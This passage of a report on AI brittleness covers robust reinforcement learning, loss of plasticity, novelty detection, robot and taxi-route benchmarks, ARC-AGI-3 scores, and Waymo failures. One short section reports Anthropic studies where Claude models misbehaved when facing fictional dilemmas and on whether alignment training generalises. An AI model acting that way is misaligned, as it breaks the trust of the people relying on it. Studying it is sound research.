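A method's stated purpose was also a poor guide to its strengths. A policy trained against an adversary that falsified its observations was also the best at coping with disturbed actions, and domain randomisation of physical properties gave the best results when commands arrived late. These methods can therefore help with changes that designers did not plan for, but a designer has to test a method to find out which changes it handles well.

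A policy with a high success rate can also exceed safety limits. In a test where a robot arm opened a drawer, domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method that also penalises unsafe behaviour. The SPiDR policy stayed within the permitted strain on the arm's joints in 84% of attempts, while the policy trained with domain randomisation exceeded it every time.

### Why an adversary is hard to train

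Keeping the policy and the adversary balanced is a difficulty specific to adversarial training, as Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) point out in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), if the adversary learns faster than the policy, its disturbances become too aggressive and training becomes unstable. A robot that falls over whatever it does cannot learn which of its actions were better.

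A weak adversary causes the opposite problem, because it covers only the disturbances it has found, while the minimum in the formula covers every environment in the set. Kim and Sreenath (2026) argue in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that approximate adversaries leave blind spots and can still make policies too cautious. New attackers found similar blind spots in the defended versions of KataGo.

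Kim and Sreenath's method uses ideas from the theory of Kullback-Leibler sets. It samples from a collection of simulated environments, which someone still has to assemble, and draws the harmful ones more often, with weights that grow exponentially with the harm. A temperature setting controls how much extra weight the worst environments get, much as $\theta$ did for the bridge. The method did better than other robust methods, including under dynamics outside the training conditions.

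### Policies that adapt while in use

The policies above do the same thing on every ramp, because they have no idea which ramp they are on. A policy with a memory can work it out from what has just happened. In 2021 Ashish Kumar and colleagues used this idea for four-legged robots, in a method called rapid motor adaptation. It trains in two stages, both in simulation:

1. Train a walking policy that receives a compressed description of the current friction, load and other properties.
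2. Train a second network to reconstruct that description from the robot's recent movements and commands.

A real robot has no direct reading of the ground's friction, so the second network estimates it from how the legs have just responded. The walking policy then adjusts to that estimate without further training.

OpenAI's hand learned to do something similar without a separate network. Its policy had a memory, and the ranges were so wide that no single way of handling the cube would have worked across all of them. The researchers tested whether the policy was using its memory to learn about the cube by making it flip a simulated cube 50 times in a row. After the 10th and 30th flips, they either erased the memory, redrew the physical properties or locked a joint of the hand.

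In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, the hand's first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4. Each interference slowed the hand down again before it recovered. Erasing the policy's memory was the most informative interference because it changed nothing about the cube or the hand, so any slowdown must have come from lost information. The timings include only the trials that reached 50 flips, which leaves out every case where the hand dropped the cube before it could adapt.

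This kind of adaptation can be fast but has limits, as the delivery robot illustrates. Suppose the robot has trained on ramps with success rates spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, and has learned to weigh its recent crossings correctly. On a new ramp, a first fall lowers the ramp's expected worth from 70 to 65.6, still just above the corridor's. A second fall in a row lowers it to 62.3, so a robot that considers only its next delivery switches to the corridor.

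Holland's bucket brigade took 26 crossings to stop choosing the polished ramp, partly because it started with a settled preference for that route. The robot with a memory also has an advantage, because its training built in which ramps are possible. But for the same reason, its estimate of a ramp's success rate can never drop below 0.5, however often the robot falls. If the corridor were worth only 40, the robot would keep trying a ramp that never worked.

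### Networks that lose the ability to learn

In the hand and the walking robot, the networks' weights stayed fixed during use, and only the contents of memory changed. Holland wanted the rules themselves to keep changing. The nearest equivalent is a network that never stops training.

Researchers have known for decades that such a network may forget old tasks. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) showed that after enough training, a network also gets worse at learning new tasks, a less familiar problem they call loss of plasticity. (*Nature* published a later version in 2024.) In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs, then another two, and so on. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's. The network itself had deteriorated,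 since the pairs came in random order and the later tasks were therefore no harder on average.

One way a network can lose its ability to learn is for some of its units to get stuck at zero. Many networks are built from units that output $\max(0, x)$, where $x$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If training changes the weights so that $x$ is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the network's error, so training no longer adjusts them and the unit stays stuck. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Dohare and colleagues saw this loss of ability with many types of unit, network and training method.

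They found that a standard penalty on large weights helped substantially, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. They also proposed continual backpropagation, which adds one step to ordinary training. After each example, it gives fresh random weights to a small fraction of the network's least-used units. With this step, the network appeared able to keep learning indefinitely.

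Continual backpropagation replaces little-used units much as Holland's genetic algorithm replaced weak rules. It could cause the kind of forgetting Wilson saw in his animat, because a unit that matters only in rare situations may look useless for a long time and be replaced.

Later researchers have looked for networks that don't need repair. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks, whose units only add and scale their inputs, do not lose plasticity. But these networks can represent only linear relationships, so the paper proposes building units from sines and cosines, which behave almost linearly over short stretches. Researchers still don't agree on what causes the loss of plasticity, and the proposed remedies also vary. Studies cited in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) link the loss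 to dormant units, to changes in the curvature of the error surface, and to churn, where an update for one input disturbs the outputs for others.

All this work concerns how well a network learns after a change. A network that keeps its plasticity still performs worse at first, as a classifier system does.

### Noticing that something has changed

A system could also check whether the world still matches its expectations. Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis proposed this remedy for brittleness in 2005 and called it the "metacognitive loop". The system keeps a list of expectations about its own performance. When events violate one, it notes the anomaly, assesses the likely cause and responds, for example by trying again, relearning or asking a person for help. Perlis's group tested the idea on simple reinforcement learners whose rewards changed partway through, and those with a monitor handled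 the change better than those without.

In tests like that one, the people who build the monitor also know what will change. The US defence research agency DARPA separated the two roles in SAIL-ON, a programme it announced in 2019. Some teams built agents and others invented novelties to test them, as *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes. The novelties could concern objects, other agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals or events. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the programme counted something as novel if it violated the assumptions in the agent's model.

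One of the test tasks was the board game Monopoly. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents. At some point the evaluators changed the game, and the change stayed in force for the remaining games. They never told the teams what the changes were. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe the agent that did best on most measures. It works as follows:

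1. Keep a record of the expected rents, prices, board positions and dice probabilities.
2. Compare the record with what happens in the game, and update it when they differ.
3. For each legal move, estimate the resulting position's worth from the updated record, counting property, expected rents and the prospect of completing a colour set.
4. Discard moves that risk bankruptcy, and make the best of the rest.

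The authors deliberately avoided training a neural network to judge positions, because they could not know which versions of the game to train it on. These are the results for the hardest novelties of each type:

| Novelty | Trials with correct detection | Games won | Games won by best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Changed values, such as rents | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Rearranged properties or colour sets | 32% | 82% | 68% |
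| New kinds of property or action | 48% | 29% | 43% |

The agent coped well with rearranged boards even though it correctly reported the novelty in only a third of trials. It read the board afresh before each move, so it could adjust to a change without reporting it. When the novelty was a new kind of property or action, the agent won barely more than the 25% of games that each of four equal players would win. Its record of the game could hold new rents and positions, but not kinds of things its designers hadn't thought of. The new rules may also have been less favourable, but a competitor won 43% of games under the same type of novelty, so at least 14 points of the drop in the agent's win rate look like regret.

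People seem to adapt better, at least in games. *NovPhy* (2023) used the SAIL-ON procedure in a physics game modelled on Angry Birds. Human players usually noticed a novelty in the first level that contained it. They then scored above 80% in most of the 40 combinations of novelty and task, but did less well where the new conditions required very precise shots.

A scoring scheme in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives full marks for completing a mission under novel conditions, half marks for recognising the novelty and aborting, and none for failing. The half marks seem right for a mission that can be called off, but would be too generous for an aircraft in flight, which cannot just stop. False alarms, which were common in Dietterich's tests, are also a problem.

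### What somebody has to foresee

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) states the requirements of the two training remedies plainly. Domain randomisation needs the real world to fall inside the range of simulations, and robust reinforcement learning needs a set of possible environments specified beforehand. The other remedies also depend on foresight, but of a different kind:

| Remedy | What somebody must foresee | What can come as a surprise |
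|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Which properties will vary, and how far | The real values within those ranges |
| Adversarial and robust training | What can go wrong, and how badly | Which of those things does the most harm |
| Adaptation from memory | The kinds of environment to practise on | Which of them the policy is in today |
| Learning that never stops | What to sense and what to reward | The change itself |
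| Monitoring | What to check, and a safe response | The cause of the violation |

Training sometimes helps beyond the limits in the first three rows. Chen and colleagues trained one policy on walking robots whose gravity, build and motor strength varied by up to 10%, then tested it with variations of up to 40%. It still coped with changed dynamics better than policies trained by their other trial-and-error methods. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small language model trained to use software tools. Training with other disturbances recovered about 27% of the performance the model had been losing to runtime errors, although it had met no such errors in training. This is apparently because it had learned to retry more persistently, which, like the delivery robot's spare battery, helps with many different problems.

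Suppose a builder unexpectedly removes the delivery robot's ramp. A robot trained by randomisation on ramps from 0.5 to 0.9, with no memory, keeps driving to the missing ramp and earns nothing. A robot trained for the worst case loses nothing, but only by luck, because it valued the ramp at only 50 and was already using the corridor. If the randomised robot has a memory, it switches to the corridor after two failed deliveries. A robot using the bucket brigade switches after five. A monitor set to raise an alarm when a parcel takes more than ten minutes to arrive does so on the first delivery.

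If a landslide then closes the corridor as well, robots trained with any of these methods have no useful action left. The monitored robot can still stop and call someone if its designers gave it a way to.

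## Experiments on general-purpose models in unfamiliar environments

The delivery robot had no useful action left after the landslide because it had learned only one job. A system that had learned thousands of jobs might have learned something that still applied. The closest thing to such a system is a general-purpose model, a neural network that trains on very broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, and can attempt tasks its developers never listed. Holland hoped that general-purpose learning would end brittleness, but he meant a system that never stopped learning, and most of these models have fixed weights by the time anyone uses them. Evidence about them also goes out of date quickly, and what researchers found about unfamiliar games in the spring of 2026 was largely wrong by September.

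### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start from a network trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots. A common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. By 2025, several models completed more than 95% of its tasks.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten of these models and changed one feature of the tasks at a time. These are the success rates, in percent, for four of them:

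| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-Fast | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 25.3 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 34.3 |

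Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the robustness of π0 and π0-Fast. The table only partly supports this, because π0 lost 87.6 points when the arm started in a different pose, more than any of the other nine models.

The models seemed to handle reworded instructions fairly well, so the researchers tried giving OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. On one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, its success rate hardly changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. Rewording had little effect because the model mostly ignored the instructions. A small drop in score can therefore indicate a fault, which is a good reason to include some changes that *should* alter the behaviour. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which also modifies LIBERO, similarly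 concludes that scores above 90% largely reflect memorised movements.

Combined changes were worse than the separate results suggested. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. The measure Fei and colleagues used is negative exactly when

$$s_{11}\,s_{00} < s_{10}\,s_{01}.$$

Suppose an arm succeeds 90% of the time normally and 60% of the time under either change alone. Each change removes a third of the successes, so if the two acted independently, the arm would succeed 40% of the time under both. A negative value means it succeeds less often than that. The values for OpenVLA-OFT were consistently negative, so testing one change at a time makes a model look more robust than it is.

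However, the models in these experiments trained first on broad data and then on LIBERO's narrow set of scenes. The second stage may have undone some of the benefit of the first, so the experiments don't cleanly test the effect of broad training.

### How much of the robots' loss was avoidable

Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings from varied versions of the tasks. With altered cameras, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so at least 37 points of the original model's loss were regret. With altered starting poses, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

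In May 2026, *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* described a model called MCF-Proto that succeeded 66.0% of the time with altered poses. The original model's regret under those poses was therefore at least 44 points, so harder tasks can't explain all of its failures. Most models express a movement in coordinates fixed to the room, so the same reach for a cup becomes a different set of numbers when the arm starts elsewhere. MCF-Proto expresses movement relative to a frame that shifts with what the robot observes. This change in how movement is represented seems to have helped more than the varied recordings did.

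Progress since then has been uneven. In September, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reported a method that trains only on the original LIBERO tasks and makes a model much less brittle under visual changes. The model was still weak when instructions or starting poses changed. In November, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested a LIBERO version of Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 at three levels of severity. Success fell from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera moved farther from its usual place, and from 59.5% to 33.5% to 16.5% as errors in the gripper's reported position increased. But success rose from 72% to 81.5% as the experimenters increased the disturbance from distracting objects.

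### Taxi routes and detours

People outside the companies that develop general-purpose models don't know exactly what most of these models were trained on. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, avoided this problem by making their own training data. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the transformers learned to predict the next item without being given a map.

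The researchers generated one set of routes using the shortest path for each ride, another using shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third using random walks. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

They then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving some way to reach the destination. These are the percentages of rides in which the network still produced a valid route:

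| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A program with the true map would complete every ride, so the whole shortfall is regret. The training examples for shortest paths averaged about 40 items, so at the 1% detour rate only about a third of rides would include any detour. Success fell by 30 points at that rate, which means that most rides with even one detour failed.

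The network trained on random walks was far more robust than the one trained on shortest paths. It was also larger and had about 30 times as many examples, but size probably doesn't explain the difference. A third network, trained on altered street lengths, was as large as the random-walk network and had ten times as many examples as the shortest-path network, yet it did worse than either. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. After forced moves, a network trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games and shortest routes rarely include the awkward positions from which a policy has to recover.

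Vafa and colleagues thought these networks contained no coherent map. Two partial routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. On a test of this, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 out of 1, and even the random-walk network scored only 0.50. The map the researchers drew from the random-walk network's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

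In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue instead that the random-walk network has a good map and uses it. From the network's internal activity, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited that activity to represent the taxi as next to its destination, the network's next turn reached the destination in at least one trial for nearly every intersection they could test.

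The network was weak at keeping track of the taxi's position. Its internal signals for thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can overpower it. This happened mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position or removed the interference, the network made far fewer illegal moves.

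This explanation seems convincing for the random-walk network, but it doesn't apply to the shortest-path network, which broke down after much milder disturbances. The explanation also shows that knowing how an environment works doesn't guarantee low regret. Richens and Everitt's theorem is the converse, that low regret implies such knowledge. Some of the remaining weakness may come from the network's design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that adding layers substantially improved performance on the taxi data, while widening them hardly helped.

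### Games nobody has played before

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI copes with novelty, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small, handmade, turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. People solved all the games without preparation. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the highest-scoring of the leading models at launch was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 0.37%.

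The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each completed level it is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{AI moves}}\right)^{2}\right\},$$

so a model that takes twice as many moves as the human reference player earns 25%. Later levels count for more. A very low score can therefore hide some early success.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why the next two models scored only 0.43% (GPT-5.5) and 0.18% (Claude Opus 4.7). The models kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. Broad training had given them many analogies but no reliable way to reject a bad one. Opus 4.7 also finished the first level of one game on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. It never recovered from that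 mistake in the second level, which required pushing shapes into place.

In the same year, the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues published a paper arguing that AI adapts poorly to new video games. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, the paper argues that game-playing policies trained by reinforcement learning specialise in one game, planning programs need a fast simulator, and language models are trained on text about games but have had little practice playing them. The paper predicted "almost certain failure" for a language model in a game it had not seen, as quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. The ARC-AGI-3 scores at the time were consistent with this prediction.

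They stopped agreeing within months. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and newer models scored much higher. The table gives each model's score with ARC Prize's standard harness and its best reported score. A harness is the software that shows a model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
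| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later standard-harness figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra with its best harness also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Since the score rewards quick learning, the model cannot have achieved its score by trying everything.

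In the spring, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. That harness was a special-purpose system, and it was brittle in the way Holland described. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code, the model instead built new tools for each game, so nobody had to foresee what a game would contain. In a maze with guards, it wrote a path-finder, added rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

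*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and Lazaro-Gredilla, 2026) describes an earlier system that also used code. A language model writes a game's rules as a program, and a search method uses that program to plan. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented for the test.

So Togelius and colleagues' prediction no longer holds for small puzzle games. Their proposed test is much harder, though, because it requires one system to win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in about the playing time a person would need. The nearest attempt is *AI GameStore* (2026), which generated 100 games based on those charts. On most of them, the best of seven models scored less than 10% of the human average. Those results are from February, before the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores,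 so they are little evidence of how models like GPT-6.2 Astra would perform. Commercial games also require fast reactions and long stretches of play, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

Many smaller models haven't made the same improvement. On ARC Prize's results page, Inkling 2 Small, from November 2026, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test of static puzzles, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scores 61.3% and 2.82%. A model that is good at inferring rules from given examples evidently isn't always good at finding them by acting.

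### The same model in different software

For a language-model agent, the environment includes the web pages it reads, the tools it calls and the harness that runs it. Changes to these can reduce its performance as much as a new camera position reduces a robot's. The small tool-using model in *AgentRobustBench*, for instance, did worse when its tools returned errors. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) lists sensitivity to prompt wording among the reasons that simply placing a language model in a video game is a poor test.

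ARC-AGI-3 provides a cleaner comparison, because the games stay the same while the harness changes. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of cutting it off, the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair if they were available to every customer and not made for the test.

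ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the alternative also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, and at least 96.7% with the alternative.

How much of this gap counts as regret depends on the baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% under the standard conditions, without it, but a player with a worse memory might not be able to reach 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under the standard conditions, so at least that much was attainable. GPT-6.2 Astra's regret under those conditions is therefore at least 10.9 points, and Gemini 4 Argon's is at least 31. Anyone who deploys these models in their own software should probably expect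 scores closer to the standard figures until they have checked.

### Behaviour taught in training

Developers also train general-purpose models to behave in certain ways, for example to be honest. The worry is that a model will be able to act well in a new situation but not be inclined to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published evidence for and against this.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. But training on cases that closely resembled the test improved behaviour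 only on that test and not on separate audits.

Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey described what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues were looking for methods that do better, and their own narrow training failed as he described. As with CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, nothing in the narrow cases separates the intended principle from a habit that suits that kind of story. Explaining the reasons in many different forms seems to favour the principle. It is less clear how far that extends, since a result of about zero on one test leaves many situations untested.

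### What counts as unfamiliar

These experiments depend on knowing which situations are new to a model. Researchers could count how often each situation occurred in the taxi networks' training data, but outsiders can't do this for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because the companies don't publish the data.

An overall score alone can't show whether a model is brittle. Suppose a model solves 98% of the games that resemble its training and 20% of those that don't. If a tenth of a test's games are unfamiliar, it scores 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 20% = 90.2%. A much less brittle model that solves 90% of both kinds scores almost the same. To tell the two models apart, a tester has to know which games are unfamiliar.

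ARC Prize scores models on games it has not released, so nobody can memorise the solutions. But it has also published some games from the collection, and a developer could build thousands of similar ones to train a model on. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, says that even carefully made earlier versions became vulnerable to overfitting as training data grew to target them. lmgame-Bench found that reinforcement learning on a single game improved performance on games the model had not seen. This result can be described either as general learning or as practice making the other games less unfamiliar.

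For the same reason, success at famous games is weak evidence. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, but players have been posting guides to that game since 2004. The tomato-sauce test is more informative, even though its scene is familiar, because a policy that had memorised the usual movement would fail it. Testers who can't find an unfamiliar environment can sometimes change a familiar one so that the memorised answer is wrong.

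### Less brittle, or brittle somewhere else

Broad training could help in two ways. It could widen the range of situations a model has trained on, though performance would still fall just as sharply outside that range. Or it could make the model better at working out what to do in unfamiliar situations.

Varied recordings mostly seem to have widened the range of conditions the robots could handle, with failures remaining outside that range. They nearly fixed the camera problem but barely helped with starting poses. Similarly, the variety of routes in the random-walk taxi network's training removed nearly all the regret from moderate detours, and the remaining failures were concentrated in long rides of a kind it had almost never seen. This is still a large practical gain, since a taxi company would much rather have a network that fails after 60 confusing moves than one that usually fails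 after a single detour.

ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence that models can do more than this. The strongest models worked out hidden rules in games they had not played, in fewer moves than most people. Even if they had practised on thousands of similar games, they still had to discover what the controls did in each new one. That requires a method for handling surprises, which no list of anticipated rules could replace. But it is too early to credit breadth alone, because OpenAI has not disclosed what changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. More reasoning, better memory or practice on puzzle games could each explain part of the rise in scores.

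ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed, deterministic rules and definite goals. Players can also experiment freely, because a wasted move only slightly reduces their efficiency. By contrast, a delivery robot that needs a dozen trials to learn to navigate an unfamiliar building will drop some parcels in the process.

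## What the records of deployed systems show

A wrong guess by a driverless taxi can delay an ambulance, which is more serious than wasting a few moves in an ARC-AGI-3 game. There is a fairly good public record of such failures because American companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Most of the well-documented cases concern Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. By October 2026 it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in over 15 American cities, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026). The software that drives a robotaxi is a policy because it chooses the car's actions, whereas a predictor, such as a program that searches sensor images for missiles, only gives a person an estimate to act on or ignore.

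### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. As an extra precaution, a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and cars waited in the road for an answer.

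Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during the outage, according to company data cited in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes these stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of cars was probably smaller because one car can stop more than once. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

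Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, and the confirmation requests had worked during smaller outages. But the plan depended on few cars needing help at the same time. Suppose 50 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 20 requests a minute, but at 60 the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait six minutes for an answer. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar mistake behind the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders' models left out the possibility that many risky loans would default together.

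Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if remote staff treat each car separately. Both points seem right, so a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have found nothing wrong.

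Waymo then gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively, and it changed its emergency staffing. The first change implies that many of the requests had been unnecessary, so at least part of the loss was regret. It is unclear how much, because the power cut also caused gridlock among human drivers.

### Driving into a flood

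On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on instead of stopping. Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had got stuck in high water in the same city on 4 April.

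Dietterich's group had found it hard to build a detector for unfamiliar things. In this case the detector worked, but the software responded wrongly. It may have only slowed the car because stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, but the recall report gives no cause.

Waymo made its first repair the same day. It changed its maps and weather controls to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, but did not change the driving policy. In Horswill's terms, it kept the cars in their habitat instead of enlarging it. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, but none had to visit a garage because a recall of this kind is a formal notice about software and operating rules.

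The first restrictions may have been too narrow. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Preventing failures with such restrictions also requires some warning, and a weather forecast can predict a storm but not a burst water main.

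### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and an engineering director gave construction and police activity as examples. Within a year, California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways over incidents of both kinds.

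The spring events in this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn incident counts from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
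| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on all the affected cars and begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides nationwide |

Waymo said that in the May events its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June update improved recognition, raised the priority of construction zones and made the cars slow down near them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three cars nevertheless entered a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The closed-lane incidents that led to the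 November recall caused no injuries or crashes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for all 4,488 of its vehicles.

This looks like what happened to KataGo, which lost to variations of an attack after its developer trained it against one version. But the comparison may be unfair to Waymo, because the June update could have made such incidents much rarer per mile without eliminating them. The recall reports don't give the freeway mileage needed to check.

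The May events also illustrate a risk of using the same policy in every car. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day. Human drivers make many mistakes too, but they are less likely to make the same one at the same time.

These failures came from the system mishandling unlit traffic signals, floods and construction zones, which any learner driver hears about. Lehman and colleagues worry mostly about a different kind of event, the kind nobody can list in advance. Recall reports probably exaggerate how often failures come from familiar events, since a company can only report a defect after somebody has identified it.

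### A software update and a school bus

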